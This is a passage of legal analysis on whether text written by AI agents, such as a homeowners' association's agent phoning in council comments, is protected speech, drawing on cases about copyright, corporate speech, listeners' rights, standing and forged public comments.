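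The oldest case is *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*. In 1882 the photographer Napoleon Sarony took portraits of Oscar Wilde. A lithographic company printed one on trade cards without permission and argued that Sarony had no copyright because the camera had made the picture. The Supreme Court sided with Sarony in 1884 because the photograph recorded his choices, including Wilde's pose, the costume and the draperies.

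*Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) reached the opposite result. Stephen Thaler tried to register a copyright in an image and listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal because authors under the Copyright Act must be human. Since Thaler had named the machine as sole author, the court did not have to decide how much human involvement copyright requires.

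The Copyright Office has tried to answer that question in its guidance by considering how much a person contributed creatively and how predictable the output was from that contribution. Suppose a user asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user can predict the subject and the rough style, but the model picks the rhymes and the words. On the Office's view, the user is not the author. The Office also notes that the same prompt can produce different outputs, which suggests that the user lacks control.

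Crawford thinks courts should ask the same two questions before treating machine output as someone's speech, and she applies them to four examples. A journalist who drafts an opinion piece and uses AI to tighten it is speaking. An artist who goes through hundreds of prompts and arranges the results is speaking only through the selection and arrangement. A campaign operative who sets a swarm of agents to write, post and optimise thousands of messages is not speaking, because he or she contributed nothing to any particular message. A website that publishes hundreds of AI-written articles a day after nominal human review presumably isn't speaking either, unless its reviewers made real editorial choices.

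To avoid deterring people who use AI for help, she adds a presumption that someone who can produce chat logs, drafts or successive prompts is the speaker, unless the other side shows that the human role was too remote or a pretext. She presumes the opposite when output comes too fast for anyone to oversee, or when it comes entirely from automated, high-level commands.

In case A, the association contributed only a single standing instruction. It could predict that the comment would oppose the apartments but not what the comment would say, so its position is roughly the same as that of the user in the Shakespeare poem example. It doesn't help the association that its agent delivered only one comment, because that comment still came entirely from a high-level command. The association might have a stronger case if it had given the agent more input.

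| What the operator did | Human contribution | What the operator could predict | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: told the agent to oppose all new apartments | The position | Which side the comment would take | Not the operator's speech |
| Case A, but with a list of approved arguments and regular checks on past comments | The position and the reasons | The side and most of the substance | Probably the operator's speech |
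| Case B: approved the text before delivery | The decision to send this text | Every word | The operator's speech |
| Case C: wrote the text | Everything | Every word | The resident's speech |

In case B, where a model wrote the whole text and the resident only approved it, copyright law would probably not treat the resident as the author. But people often speak in words they did not write, as when they sign a petition or read out a statement that a neighbour drafted. The Supreme Court recognised this in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston*, a 1995 case about a parade, when it held that a speaker need not have created each item in a communication. Salib's idea of adoption deals with case B more directly than authorship does.

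Copyright also fits case A badly. It protects the way an author expresses an idea but leaves the idea free for anyone to use. The Copyright Office can therefore disregard the idea behind a prompt, and it says that prompts may convey an idea without controlling its expression. The First Amendment does protect ideas, and the association supplied an opinion close to the centre of that protection, on whether a city should allow more apartments. A defender of the test could answer that any member can still phone in and give that opinion, so the association has lost only a machine's elaboration. That is a fair point at a public meeting, though less so for a small group whose members all work in the evening.

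Crawford also argues that if limiting copyright to human authors is good enough to promote the progress of science, copyright's constitutional purpose, then limiting free speech to human speakers should be good enough too. But anyone may still publish a text that the Copyright Office refuses to register, whereas the government may be able to suppress a text that a court holds is not speech.

### Justice Barrett's question and the Garcia order

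The Supreme Court has not decided whether AI-written text is speech. The nearest discussion is Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts by its own standards. Barrett agreed, but asked how far this holds when software makes the decisions. If a platform's owners want to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, an algorithm that finds those posts just carries out the owners' choice. But Barrett asked whether "a human being with First Amendment rights" has made an expressive choice at all if the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool", tell it to remove "hateful" content, and leave it to work out what counts as hateful.

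She left the question open and wrote only for herself. Case A falls somewhere between her examples. The association named the subject and told its agent which side to take, like the owners who target posts about a candidate, but it left the arguments to the agent. A closer match for the instruction about hateful content would be a homeowner telling an agent to protect property values, and the agent then deciding for itself that apartments were a threat.

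A federal trial court in Florida was the first to rely on Barrett's question in a case about chatbot text. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued for wrongful death over her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died after months of conversations with an AI character. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, relying mainly on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Conway allowed the company to raise that right but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She thought the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech, or how a chatbot resembles the video games and social media sites that courts have protected.

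This ruling left open whether AI output is speech. On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether the case can continue. The company could have raised its argument again with evidence. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free speech group FIRE, which calls the First Amendment analysis "cursory". The case settled in January 2026, before the question went any further. In April the court gave the parties more time to request a final order or reopen the case, according to a court document in Ferraro Law's *Demonstrably Untrue Claim Ends Google Teen Harm Fee Bid* (2026), and by June the remaining dispute was over a law firm's claim to fees.

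*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, also criticizes the order's reasoning. It argues that strung-together words are obviously speech and that the only sensible question is who is speaking. Goldman adds that Barrett's concurrence is not law. He also calls Conway's point that a chatbot is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights a straw man, since the defendants were companies and nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot. His criticism would not help the agent in case A, but it would lead a court to consider whether the association is the speaker.

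No reported ruling in 2026 appears to have decided whether text from an AI model is speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reports that in August a federal district court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects a platform's decision to block content but not its decision to recommend it. That ruling bears on Barrett's question about algorithms but doesn't address who speaks through a comment. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, and that a victim's widow has urged the court to reject it. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel for congressional staff on 22 September, the moderator read out a text message about AI and free speech in which his wife asked,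 "But it's not people?" Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who answered first, thought that AI output is speech in some cases but not in others.

### A cat, some macaques and foreign affiliates

Judges have been more willing to rule on animals. In *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), a Georgia couple who collected money from passers-by for performances by their talking cat, Blackie, were required to buy a business licence. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the licensing law and, in a footnote, rejected any claim that the city had infringed Blackie's free speech, because a cat is not a "person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. The court added that his owners had no need to assert his rights, since Blackie could clearly speak for himself. Salib describes this as the only federal appeals ruling on whether animals have First Amendment rights. The footnote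 is joking in tone, but nobody has seriously argued that it was wrong.

Crawford cites a newer case about captive macaques, *PETA v. National Institute of Mental Health*. PETA, the animal rights group, asked the institute to install a live video feed in a laboratory so that PETA could receive the monkeys' communications around the clock. Judge Paula Xinis of the federal district court in Maryland dismissed the suit on 13 February 2026. Simpson explains in *PETA's Monkey Speech Claim Fails* that Xinis found the court had no jurisdiction, partly because the government was immune from this kind of suit and partly because PETA lacked standing, meaning an injury that the law recognises. The ruling was therefore narrower than Crawford's description of it as a holding that the right to listen does not extend to nonhuman speakers.

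The Volokh Conspiracy's *No First Amendment Right to Force Government to Provide Live Feed* (2026) excerpts the opinion, which depended heavily on the specifics of PETA's case. Xinis wrote that PETA's interest in listening was not legally protected "as pleaded", and that PETA had cited no authority for treating the macaques' sounds and movements as speech. Even if the macaques were willing speakers, PETA had shown no specific connection to them. It was also asking the government to build a new channel. In case A, by contrast, the association has a connection to its agent, the agent uses English, and the council already runs a phone line.

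The foreign-speaker cases are more useful to a city because they involve people with something to say. *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) concerned American groups that fought AIDS abroad with federal money. Congress required recipients to have a policy opposing prostitution, and the groups objected to applying this condition to their foreign affiliates. The Supreme Court held that the affiliates, as foreign organisations operating abroad, had no First Amendment rights. So speech can be intelligent, sincere and relevant to American policy without giving the speaker a constitutional claim. This is a good answer to the argument that an AI agent should have rights because its comments are worth hearing. Whether Americans have a right to hear such speakers is a separate question.

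The 2020 decision also relied on corporate law. The affiliates were legally separate from the American groups, so the Americans could not treat a restriction on the affiliates as a restriction on themselves. An AI agent has no separate legal existence. It cannot hold property or sign contracts in its own name, and it cannot be sued. The decision supports denying rights to the agent, but it would do little to help a city against the operator.

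One reason courts give for denying rights to animals is that rights go with duties, which animals cannot take on. The same reasoning applies to machines. New York's highest court relied on it in 2022 when it refused to order the release of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. California's findings that AI lacks "moral agency" follow similar reasoning. The argument also has a practical side at council meetings, where a city can remove an abusive speaker or bar that person from later meetings, and someone the speaker defames can sue. These consequences don't deter software, though they might deter its operator.

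### Corporations, and agents with a known operator

Corporations have speech rights, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Salib and Crawford argue that this does not justify giving AI agents speech rights, because a corporation has only the rights of the people behind it. Salib uses the example of Alabama pastors who write a plea for the civil rights movement and are sued for defamation. The First Amendment protects them, and it would make no sense for them to lose that protection by forming a company to print the plea. The company can therefore claim the same protection, but no more than the pastors had. Salib adds that no Supreme Court justice has ever suggested that a corporation could have greater speech rights than its members.

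Salib argues here that if nobody at an AI developer such as OpenAI means what a model has written, the text does not become the company's own speech just because the company is a corporation. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, disputed this in Lawfare in 2024. He sees no reason to treat an AI company, which guides a model by choosing training data and fine-tuning it, differently from a publisher, which guides a newspaper by hiring reporters and setting procedures. But reporters mean what they write and editors read it before it goes to print, which weakens the comparison.

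In case A the association would sue, not the developer, and the association is the kind of body whose speech is protected under the reply about corporations. It consists of identifiable people, some of whom decided to oppose new apartments. If corporate speech is protected because it carries human choices, this choice should count. The association has the same rights as its members, so whether the protection extends to the agent's three minutes of argument depends on how a court would treat one homeowner who gave an agent the same instruction. The reply about corporations therefore defeats any claim by the agent itself but leaves the operator's claim unresolved.

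Branum, who works on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes a very similar case. A campaign volunteer tells an agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later it is still writing and posting its own advocacy. The volunteer had something to communicate and started the process, but no person wrote, chose or adopted any particular post. Branum is mainly concerned with proof, because text rarely shows who stands behind it. The result may therefore depend on whether the speaker must prove human involvement or the government must disprove it. Across the internet, that could push everyone towards identity checks. A council has an easier job, because its clerk can ask whom the agent represents and whether anyone has approved the comment. If the city required a named person to approve each comment before delivery, case A would become case B, and the only added burden on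 the association would be the few minutes it takes to read a page.

Liability law is a closer guide than lobbying to whether an association speaks when it sends an AI agent to a public meeting. A lobbyist's testimony is clearly speech even if the association never checked the script, but the lobbyist is a person with rights, so the comparison cannot show whether an association can speak through a proxy that has none. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that when an AI agent gets into a computer system, a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Techdirt notes that the hard part is working out which person. If an agent's break-in is some person's act, it seems odd to say that no person is speaking when an agent comments to a city council.

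Still, the law often holds people responsible for things they never said or intended, as when an employer is liable for an employee's careless driving. But copyright law sometimes excuses the operator of a system that copies automatically, because the operator did not choose to copy. A court could draw on either approach. The association's case is stronger for its position on the apartments, which its members chose, than for the agent's arguments. The case would be weaker still if the association had given the agent only a vague goal and left it to pick a side.

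If a court fully accepted the no-speaker argument, the ban on viewpoint discrimination would not apply to agents' comments, and a council could admit agents that support new apartments while refusing the association's. *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) may limit this. The Supreme Court held there that a city could not single out fighting words about race and a few other subjects, even though government may prohibit fighting words as a category. But fighting words are still somebody's speech, so the rule may not extend to agents. A council that refused only agents opposed to apartments would be doing it to keep the association's opinion out of the meeting, which would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the association wasn't speaking.

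## The case that exclusion restricts what people may say and hear

People who oppose excluding AI agents usually concede that a machine has no First Amendment rights. They rely instead on the rights of the person who sent the agent and the people who would have heard it. They argue that if hanging up on an agent cuts off a resident's own comment, or keeps the public from hearing an argument about a rezoning, the city has restricted speech and must justify the restriction under forum doctrine.

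### Speaking through a tool

The best-known version of the argument about senders is in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023). They treat an AI model as a tool for speaking, whether a person uses it to draft a text, fill gaps in one or do background research. The First Amendment has long covered such tools, starting with the printing press. Their closest modern precedent is the right to film police officers at work in public, which several federal appeals courts have recognized. Someone who films an arrest is not yet saying anything, but the courts protect the filming because it lets that person tell others later. Volokh and colleagues think AI programs deserve the same protection as cameras.

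The tool argument fits case B well. The resident who works nights approved the text and the agent only delivers it, so a clerk who strikes the agent from the list also strikes the resident's comment. Salib would agree that the resident is speaking, since the resident adopted the words. The tool argument doesn't settle the remaining dispute, which is whether the city may insist that the resident call in personally. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), one of the filming cases, the court allowed for reasonable limits on the time, place and manner of filming. A city could likewise argue that its rule leaves the resident free to speak and excludes only one means of delivery.

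The camera comparison works less well for case A. Volokh and colleagues note that a camera's user decides what to record and when, just as a model's user decides what to ask. The association made only the most general of these decisions, and its agent found the agenda item, picked the hearing and wrote the words. An unattended security camera that streams a street to the internet is a closer match, because its owner chose the street but none of the particular events it broadcasts.

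Mark and Scher's comparison to political spending helps the association more. The Supreme Court protects spending on political speech, and they think people who use a model to amplify their position have a similar claim. They accept that a model gives its user less control than a paintbrush, and that an agent may go far beyond what the user had in mind. But they doubt a court would find that the user had spoken "unintentionally", because a person who uses an unpredictable tool is still speaking.

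However, in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a campaign finance case, the Supreme Court gave strong protection to people who pay for their own message and weaker protection to people who donate to a candidate. A donation shows support without giving the reasons for it, and someone else turns the money into argument. The association in case A did something very similar, since it told the agent that it opposed the apartments and left the agent to come up with the reasons. If a court followed *Buckley*, it would find that the association had expressed something, but that the city needed less justification for a limit that still let the association state its opposition in another way. The match isn't exact, because a candidate who spends a donation has speech rights and an agent has none.

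The company that built the model has a weaker claim than the operator. Volokh and colleagues would give developers some protection for the way they shape a model, but they worry that the same reasoning would protect too much. A corporation's hiring and budget decisions also affect what it says, and the First Amendment presumably does not cover all of them. They cite the law professor Dan Burk, who compares AI text to patterns in clouds, in which people find meanings that nobody put there. Whether developers or deployers have rights in output that nobody involved could have predicted is, they say, a hard question, though they think courts may never need to answer it.

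They think the claim is stronger when a small group carefully tunes a model to express the group's views. The property owners could strengthen their claim by training a model on their past testimony, but approving each comment before it is delivered would be much cheaper.

### Whether speech needs a human author

Daniel Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the search for a human speaker a "misguided side quest". In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), he argues that courts ask whether expression communicates something and have never required that a human compose it.

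This argument rests mainly on two decisions. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated computer code as speech because people can read and assess the information in it, even though its main purpose is to run a machine. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that games communicate ideas through both devices familiar from books and features of their own. Players' choices affect what happens on the screen, so nobody composes each sequence of events in advance, but the games still received full protection. Lyons adds that courts have protected recipes, instruction manuals and even wordless acts such as burning a flag. He finds it strange that an armband can be speech but sentences written in answer to a person's prompt might not be.

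On this approach, case A is easy because a comment in English about whether a city should allow more apartments communicates ideas, even if no one at the association has read it.

The Supreme Court came close to Lyons's approach in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), which concerned a Massachusetts law against corporate spending on referendums. The Court first asked whether the law abridged expression that the First Amendment was meant to protect, rather than whether corporations have speech rights. A court that did the same in case A would begin with the comment about apartments and might never ask what an AI agent is.

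But people were behind the expression in all these cases. Programmers wrote the code in *Corley*, designers built the game worlds in which players make choices in *Brown*, and the bank's managers in *Bellotti* had a position on the referendum. Anonymous speech, another of Lyons's examples, has an author whose name the reader doesn't know. None of these courts required a human author, but none had to decide whether text without one is speech.

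Flag burning may count against Lyons, because under the Supreme Court's test, whether conduct is expressive depends on whether the person intended to convey a message, as well as whether others would understand it. Mark and Scher point out that someone who accidentally drops a flag into a fire has not expressed anything. Lyons could fairly reply that courts look for intent because conduct is ambiguous, and don't usually ask about it before treating words as speech. The association in case A intended to convey opposition, so even if intent is required, it could claim that part of the comment as its speech.

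Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, supports this conclusion more reluctantly. Mei argues that current doctrine protects AI-generated content that bears on self-government, unlike a car alarm or a GPS route, and that people remain involved throughout as designers, prompters and readers. Protection would end only if a system became so independent that no human had any part in producing its output. The association's standing instruction would be enough human involvement to keep that protection. But Mei also thinks this body of law is drifting from its democratic purposes and needs rebuilding, so a city might cite the article when asking a court to depart from current doctrine.

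Even if a court agrees that the agent's comment is speech, the city may still win. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order against a man who had posted code that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the code did rather than what it communicated.

### Three cases about the right to hear

Volokh and colleagues consider listeners' rights the strongest argument for protecting AI output. If the First Amendment exists to help people govern themselves and find the truth, it should protect readers as well as writers. The Supreme Court has upheld or recognised listeners' rights in several cases where the speaker had no rights or did not sue.

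The most important case is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A 1962 federal law required the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from abroad that the Treasury considered "communist political propaganda", and the Post Office destroyed it unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. In July 1963 it held a copy of the *Peking Review*, an English-language magazine published by the Chinese government, addressed to the philosopher Corliss Lamont. Lamont did not subscribe and did not know who had sent it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda*. He sued instead of returning the card. The Post Office then said it was treating his lawsuit as a request for his mail and asked him to drop the case.

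The Supreme Court struck down the law because the card burdened the addressee's own First Amendment rights. It did not rely on any right of the sender. Schoolteachers, for example, might be afraid to ask for something the government had labelled propaganda. Justice William Brennan wrote in a concurrence that the case might have been troublesome if Lamont had relied on a foreign government's rights. But Lamont had claimed a right to receive the magazine, and Brennan wrote that without such a right there would be a "barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers". The Knight Institute describes *Lamont* as the first case to hold definitively that listeners have First Amendment rights of their own.

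In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the speakers had rights, but their customers brought the suit. Virginia barred pharmacists from advertising the prices of prescription drugs. A drug retailer and one of its pharmacists had challenged the law and lost in 1969. A woman who needed prescription drugs every day then sued, along with two organisations with many members who used them. They had good reason to want the advertisements, since the same antibiotic cost anywhere from $1.20 to $9.00 in one part of the state. The Supreme Court ruled for the customers, holding that if pharmacists have a right to advertise, customers have a matching right to receive the advertising and can go to court to protect it.

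The Supreme Court's *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) is the least encouraging of the three for listeners. Stanford and several other universities had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian journalist and Marxist, to speak in 1969. The government refused him a visa, and he gave one of his talks to a New York meeting by transatlantic telephone. Mandel had no constitutional right to enter the country, so the case depended on the American professors who wanted to hear him and debate with him.

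The Court accepted that the professors had a First Amendment interest but ruled against them 6-3. Congress has nearly complete power over the admission of foreigners, and the Court would not look behind a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for refusing a visa. It also worried that the professors' argument would apply to almost every excluded speaker, since nearly all of them have someone who wants to hear them, and that judges would have to decide whose audience was large enough or whose ideas were good enough.

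That worry applies to AI agents too. If one resident's wish to hear an agent could force a council to admit it, any operator could get an agent into a meeting by having a friend ask to hear it. A city has nothing like Congress's power over the border, but it controls its own agenda. In a limited public forum, it only has to show that its rule is reasonable and viewpoint-neutral.

### Listeners without a human speaker

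A city can also answer that people wrote the *Peking Review*, set the drug prices and gave the lectures. The Court noted in the Virginia case that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker". The magazine in Lamont had a speaker, even if that speaker may have had no First Amendment rights. Mark and Scher think that listeners benefit from speech, but that hearing a sound, such as a tree falling, does not make it speech.

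Volokh and colleagues reply that a text's value to its reader doesn't depend on whether its author has rights. Courts have often said that the dead have no constitutional rights, yet readers have a protected interest in reading Aristotle, Galileo and Machiavelli. This shows that an author need not have rights, but not that a text can do without an author, since Aristotle presumably meant what he wrote. Their stronger example is a state that restricts AI output criticising the government. If listeners had no right to receive text from AI, the state could allow chatbot output that praised the governor and penalise output that criticised him, and nobody could challenge this in court without first finding a human speaker behind each answer. That would be a very large gap in the First Amendment, and it is the best reason to think that listeners' rights cover AI text.

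The "willing speaker" requirement may also be narrower than it sounds. In the Virginia case, the Court's evidence of willing speakers was an agreed statement that some pharmacies would advertise if the law allowed it. This established that the law was keeping the prices from customers. In case A, the association is willing to speak and its agent is on the line, so only the clerk is preventing the speech.

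Still, banning AI criticism of the government differs greatly from refusing to let an AI agent address a council. The law professor Lawrence Lessig has argued that having listeners does not protect all political speech. He cites *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), in which a federal court upheld a ban on campaign contributions and spending by certain foreigners, even though American voters could have heard the speech that money would have funded. Volokh and colleagues answer that *Bluman* reflects special rules for foreigners who take part in specific governmental processes, such as elections.

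Their answer defends the right to read a chatbot's output, but it also gives cities a useful distinction, because a public comment session is a governmental process too. A city could say that residents may read anything an AI writes, but only members of the political community may take part in the city's decisions. The findings in SB 1159 draw a similar line.

The comparison with elections is weaker because speakers at a comment session offer arguments but do not decide anything, and because some cities, like Homestead, let nonresidents speak. A city that hears from a developer's out-of-state consultant would have trouble arguing that it excluded an agent to protect local self-government.

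### What *Murthy* requires of a listener

A listener who wants to challenge a rule against AI agents also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The Supreme Court made standing harder for listeners to show in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms to suppress posts, mostly about COVID-19. They argued in part that they had a right to read what other people would have posted. The Court called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any user sue over the censorship of anyone whose speech they claimed an interest in. It held that a listener must have a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker".

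The Court used two of the earlier cases as examples of a sufficient connection. The professors had invited Mandel, and the consumers in Virginia needed the drugs whose prices the pharmacists could not advertise. By contrast, the *Murthy* plaintiffs said unfettered speech on social media was critical to their work as scientists, pundits and activists, but could not point to a specific instance of moderation that had harmed them. The states had not named any speaker or topic they had been unable to follow.

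A resident who simply thinks councils should hear from AI agents would therefore lose at the first step. Neighbors of the proposed apartments who came to the meeting to hear the arguments about them would have a better claim, because they could name the speaker, the topic and the evening the clerk hung up.

It is less clear how close the neighbours' connection to the association would have to be. The consumers did not need to be customers of a particular pharmacy, and Lamont had no relationship with whoever sent him the magazine. But the pharmacists wanted to reach people like the consumers, and the magazine was addressed to Lamont. The association's agent was speaking to the council, so the neighbours look more like people who overheard. They could strengthen their position by inviting the agent, as the professors invited Mandel, although a court might be suspicious of an invitation made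 only to start a lawsuit.

In case A, the listeners also have trouble saying what they missed. The consumers knew they were missing prices, but the neighbours know only that they missed some arguments against apartments, because no human has read the comment. The operator could probably solve this by producing the text from the agent's records, but the comment might only repeat what six residents had already said.

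### The council and everyone else in the room

The main listener at a comment session is the council, and the Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that government has no constitutional duty to listen to anyone. *Lamont* does not help the case against exclusion, because Lamont wanted to be free to receive his mail. Brennan noted in the same case that people who did not want such mail could already tell the Post Office to stop delivering it. If a comment is like a letter, a council that excludes AI agents is like an addressee who refuses mail.

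However, other residents also sit in the room, watch the broadcast or read the minutes later. When a clerk hangs up on an agent, the council is also deciding what those residents can hear. This is the strongest form of the listener argument in a public meeting, and it raises the question of whether they could get the same words elsewhere.

Listeners could usually get the same message another way. The association could post its agent's comment online, email it to every household on the street or have a member read it aloud at the same meeting. Anyone who wants more arguments against apartments can ask an AI model for them. But the Supreme Court has been wary of this argument. In the Virginia case it refused to accept that government may restrict speech merely because the message was available elsewhere. In *Mandel* it was reluctant to hold that books, tapes and telephone calls eliminated the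 professors' interest in hearing Mandel in person.

But the Court in *Mandel* relied on the particular qualities of sustained, face-to-face debate, and a three-minute statement by phone has few of them. The Court also said that other ways of reaching Mandel's ideas might be relevant if it had to weigh the professors' rights against the government's interests. A court deciding whether a rule is reasonable in a limited public forum can consider such alternatives. The listeners would have a better case at a meeting where members question the speakers, because an agent, unlike a posted text, can answer questions.

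How much other listeners lose when an AI agent is excluded also depends on what they want from a comment. If they want arguments, an agent may supply very good ones. Volokh and colleagues mention John Stuart Mill's view that people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them, and correctly reply that the First Amendment also protects a devil's advocate. But people at a comment session partly want to learn how strongly their neighbours feel, and the agent in case A tells them little about that beyond the association's general opposition.

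Listeners may have an interest in keeping agents out. If agents took all ten of Austin's speaking slots, the audience would lose the chance to hear ten residents. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court relied on listeners' rights to uphold a rule that made broadcasters air opposing views, reasoning that the public's right to hear a range of ideas was the crucial one. Volokh and colleagues describe broadcasting as a narrow exception that the Court has resisted extending, so a city could not rely on *Red Lion* directly, but the Court's reasoning is still relevant to a forum with ten slots. That reasoning does not justify excluding an agent when slots are empty, and it has little to do with written comments, which don't compete for time.

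Readers sometimes need a comment to be in the written record, not just online. Under the California Environmental Quality Act, a challenger can generally sue only over objections that some "person" raised with the agency before it decided. SB 1159, in the text on GovBuddy, excludes AI systems from that act's definition of "person". If an agent were the only commenter to notice that a project would drain a wetland, a neighbour who later wanted to sue on that ground might find that legally nobody had raised it. The neighbour could prevent this by emailing the same objection before the deadline, but would first have to notice what the agent had found.

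### Who could bring a suit

**The operator.** The association in case A and the resident in case B have the simplest claim to standing, because the clerk refused to hear a comment they had sent. The association would still have to persuade the court that the comment was its speech, but that affects whether it wins, not whether it may sue. To get an order against future exclusions, it would also need to show a substantial risk that the city will refuse its comments again, as *Murthy* requires. A standing instruction to oppose every apartment project makes that risk easy to show, since the agent will call again the next time one is on the agenda.

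A neighbour or regular attendee who sued as a listener would have to show the connection to the speaker that *Murthy* requires. Such a suit would be most useful if the operator wanted to speak but couldn't afford to sue or didn't want to. If the operator no longer wanted to speak, the listener would probably have no case, because there would be no willing speaker.

An AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic would struggle to show any injury from one city's rule, because it has no position on the rezoning and loses almost nothing if an agent can't speak there. A vendor of AI advocacy campaigns, such as CiviClick, could point to lost customers. Courts have sometimes let sellers assert their customers' rights. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge a law that discriminated against young men who wanted to buy beer. The judge in the *Garcia* case likewise let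 Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, although the company was the defendant there.

An AI agent could not sue under 42 U.S.C. § 1983, the statute people normally use to bring constitutional claims against cities, because the statute gives a claim to a citizen "or other person" and an agent is neither. This result does not depend on SB 1159, because state law does not decide who counts as a person under a federal civil rights statute.

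A city might try to avoid a ruling as the Post Office did with Lamont, by letting the agent speak once and telling the court that the dispute is over. In a companion case, the government's lawyer handed the plaintiff his withheld mail in the courtroom. The Supreme Court decided both cases anyway. By then the Post Office required a separate request for each item, and the government conceded that this change meant the dispute was not over. An operator today could also ask for nominal damages, which may be as little as a dollar. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Court held that a person whose rights the government has already violated can continue a suit by asking for such damages.

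## The case for rules against deception instead of rules against AI

A third position is that government should punish deception rather than restrict AI. Someone sent the South Coast air board letters in the names of residents, at least three of whom knew nothing about them. This would be just as wrong if a person had typed every letter by hand. The resident in case B has deceived nobody, but a ban on AI agents treats that resident and the sender of the letters alike. It also misses people who forge submissions without AI, who may account for most of the false sign-ins in Washington State.

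Rules against deception also have a legal advantage. A government that punishes forgery doesn't have to decide whether a model's text is anybody's speech, because the forger and the victim are both people. But the First Amendment protects some lies, and finding out who is lying about being human can burden honest speakers more than it burdens forgers.

### Forged names and invented people

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a Southern California water board, told a public meeting that he was a retired Marine who had received the Medal of Honor. He had never served. Federal prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about having military decorations. The Supreme Court struck the act down in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Four justices wrote that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. Two more agreed with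 the result but thought a narrower law, such as one requiring proof of specific harm, might survive.

None of the six doubted that government may punish many kinds of lies, including fraud, perjury and false statements to federal officials about official business. The four justices explained that laws against impersonating an officer do more than restrict false speech, because they protect "the integrity of Government processes". The same reasoning can support a law against forged comments. Unlike Alvarez's boast, which gained him nothing, a forged letter misstates a real person's opinion to officials who are about to vote.

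Ordinary fraud law is less suited to forged comments. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed a state to sue fundraisers for fraud but noted that the state must prove they knowingly made a false statement of a material fact, intended to mislead, and succeeded in misleading someone. One letter among 20,000 rarely changes a vote, and the South Coast district could not say whether all of them together had done so. A law against false attribution avoids this problem if the offence is misusing the name.

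Such a law also avoids the weakness of laws against lying in politics, which require officials to decide whether a political argument is true. After *Alvarez*, federal appeals courts struck down a Minnesota law against false statements about ballot questions and an Ohio law against false statements about candidates. An official who suspects that a letter is forged can check by asking the person named on it.

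Laws against deception by AI can still go too far. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 1159, lawsuits have blocked two of the three laws on election deepfakes that California passed in 2024, including a ban on distributing certain deceptively altered campaign material. One of the plaintiffs had made a parody video with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. A forged comment to a city council is much less likely to be a joke, but someone will eventually submit one under an obviously fake name.

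SB 1159's ban on using AI to fake a person's participation, section 8319 of the Government Code, is mostly consistent with these cases. It requires knowledge, applies only to dealings with government, and allows pseudonyms. A resident who drafts a comment with AI and signs it "Concerned Neighbor" has not lied about whether a person took part, but someone who uses AI to send fifty comments under fifty invented names has. The section has no exception for obvious jokes, though a court could reasonably hold that signing as a cartoon character does not "falsely represent" anything.

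If the goal is to prevent deception, the section's limit to AI makes little sense, because a consultant who pays students to forge letters by hand does the same harm. California has had a criminal law against online impersonation since 2010, but it requires a purpose to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud, and it protects only actual people, so a forger who invents residents would not violate it.

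New York has shown that a state can act against mass forgery without a rule about AI. In 2021 its attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 net neutrality docket were fake. Marketing companies hired for a campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted millions of them in real people's names without consent, and three of those companies agreed to pay more than $4 million. A college student on the other side had used automated software to submit 7.7 million comments under made-up names. The investigation took about four years and ended long after the commission had repealed its net neutrality rules.

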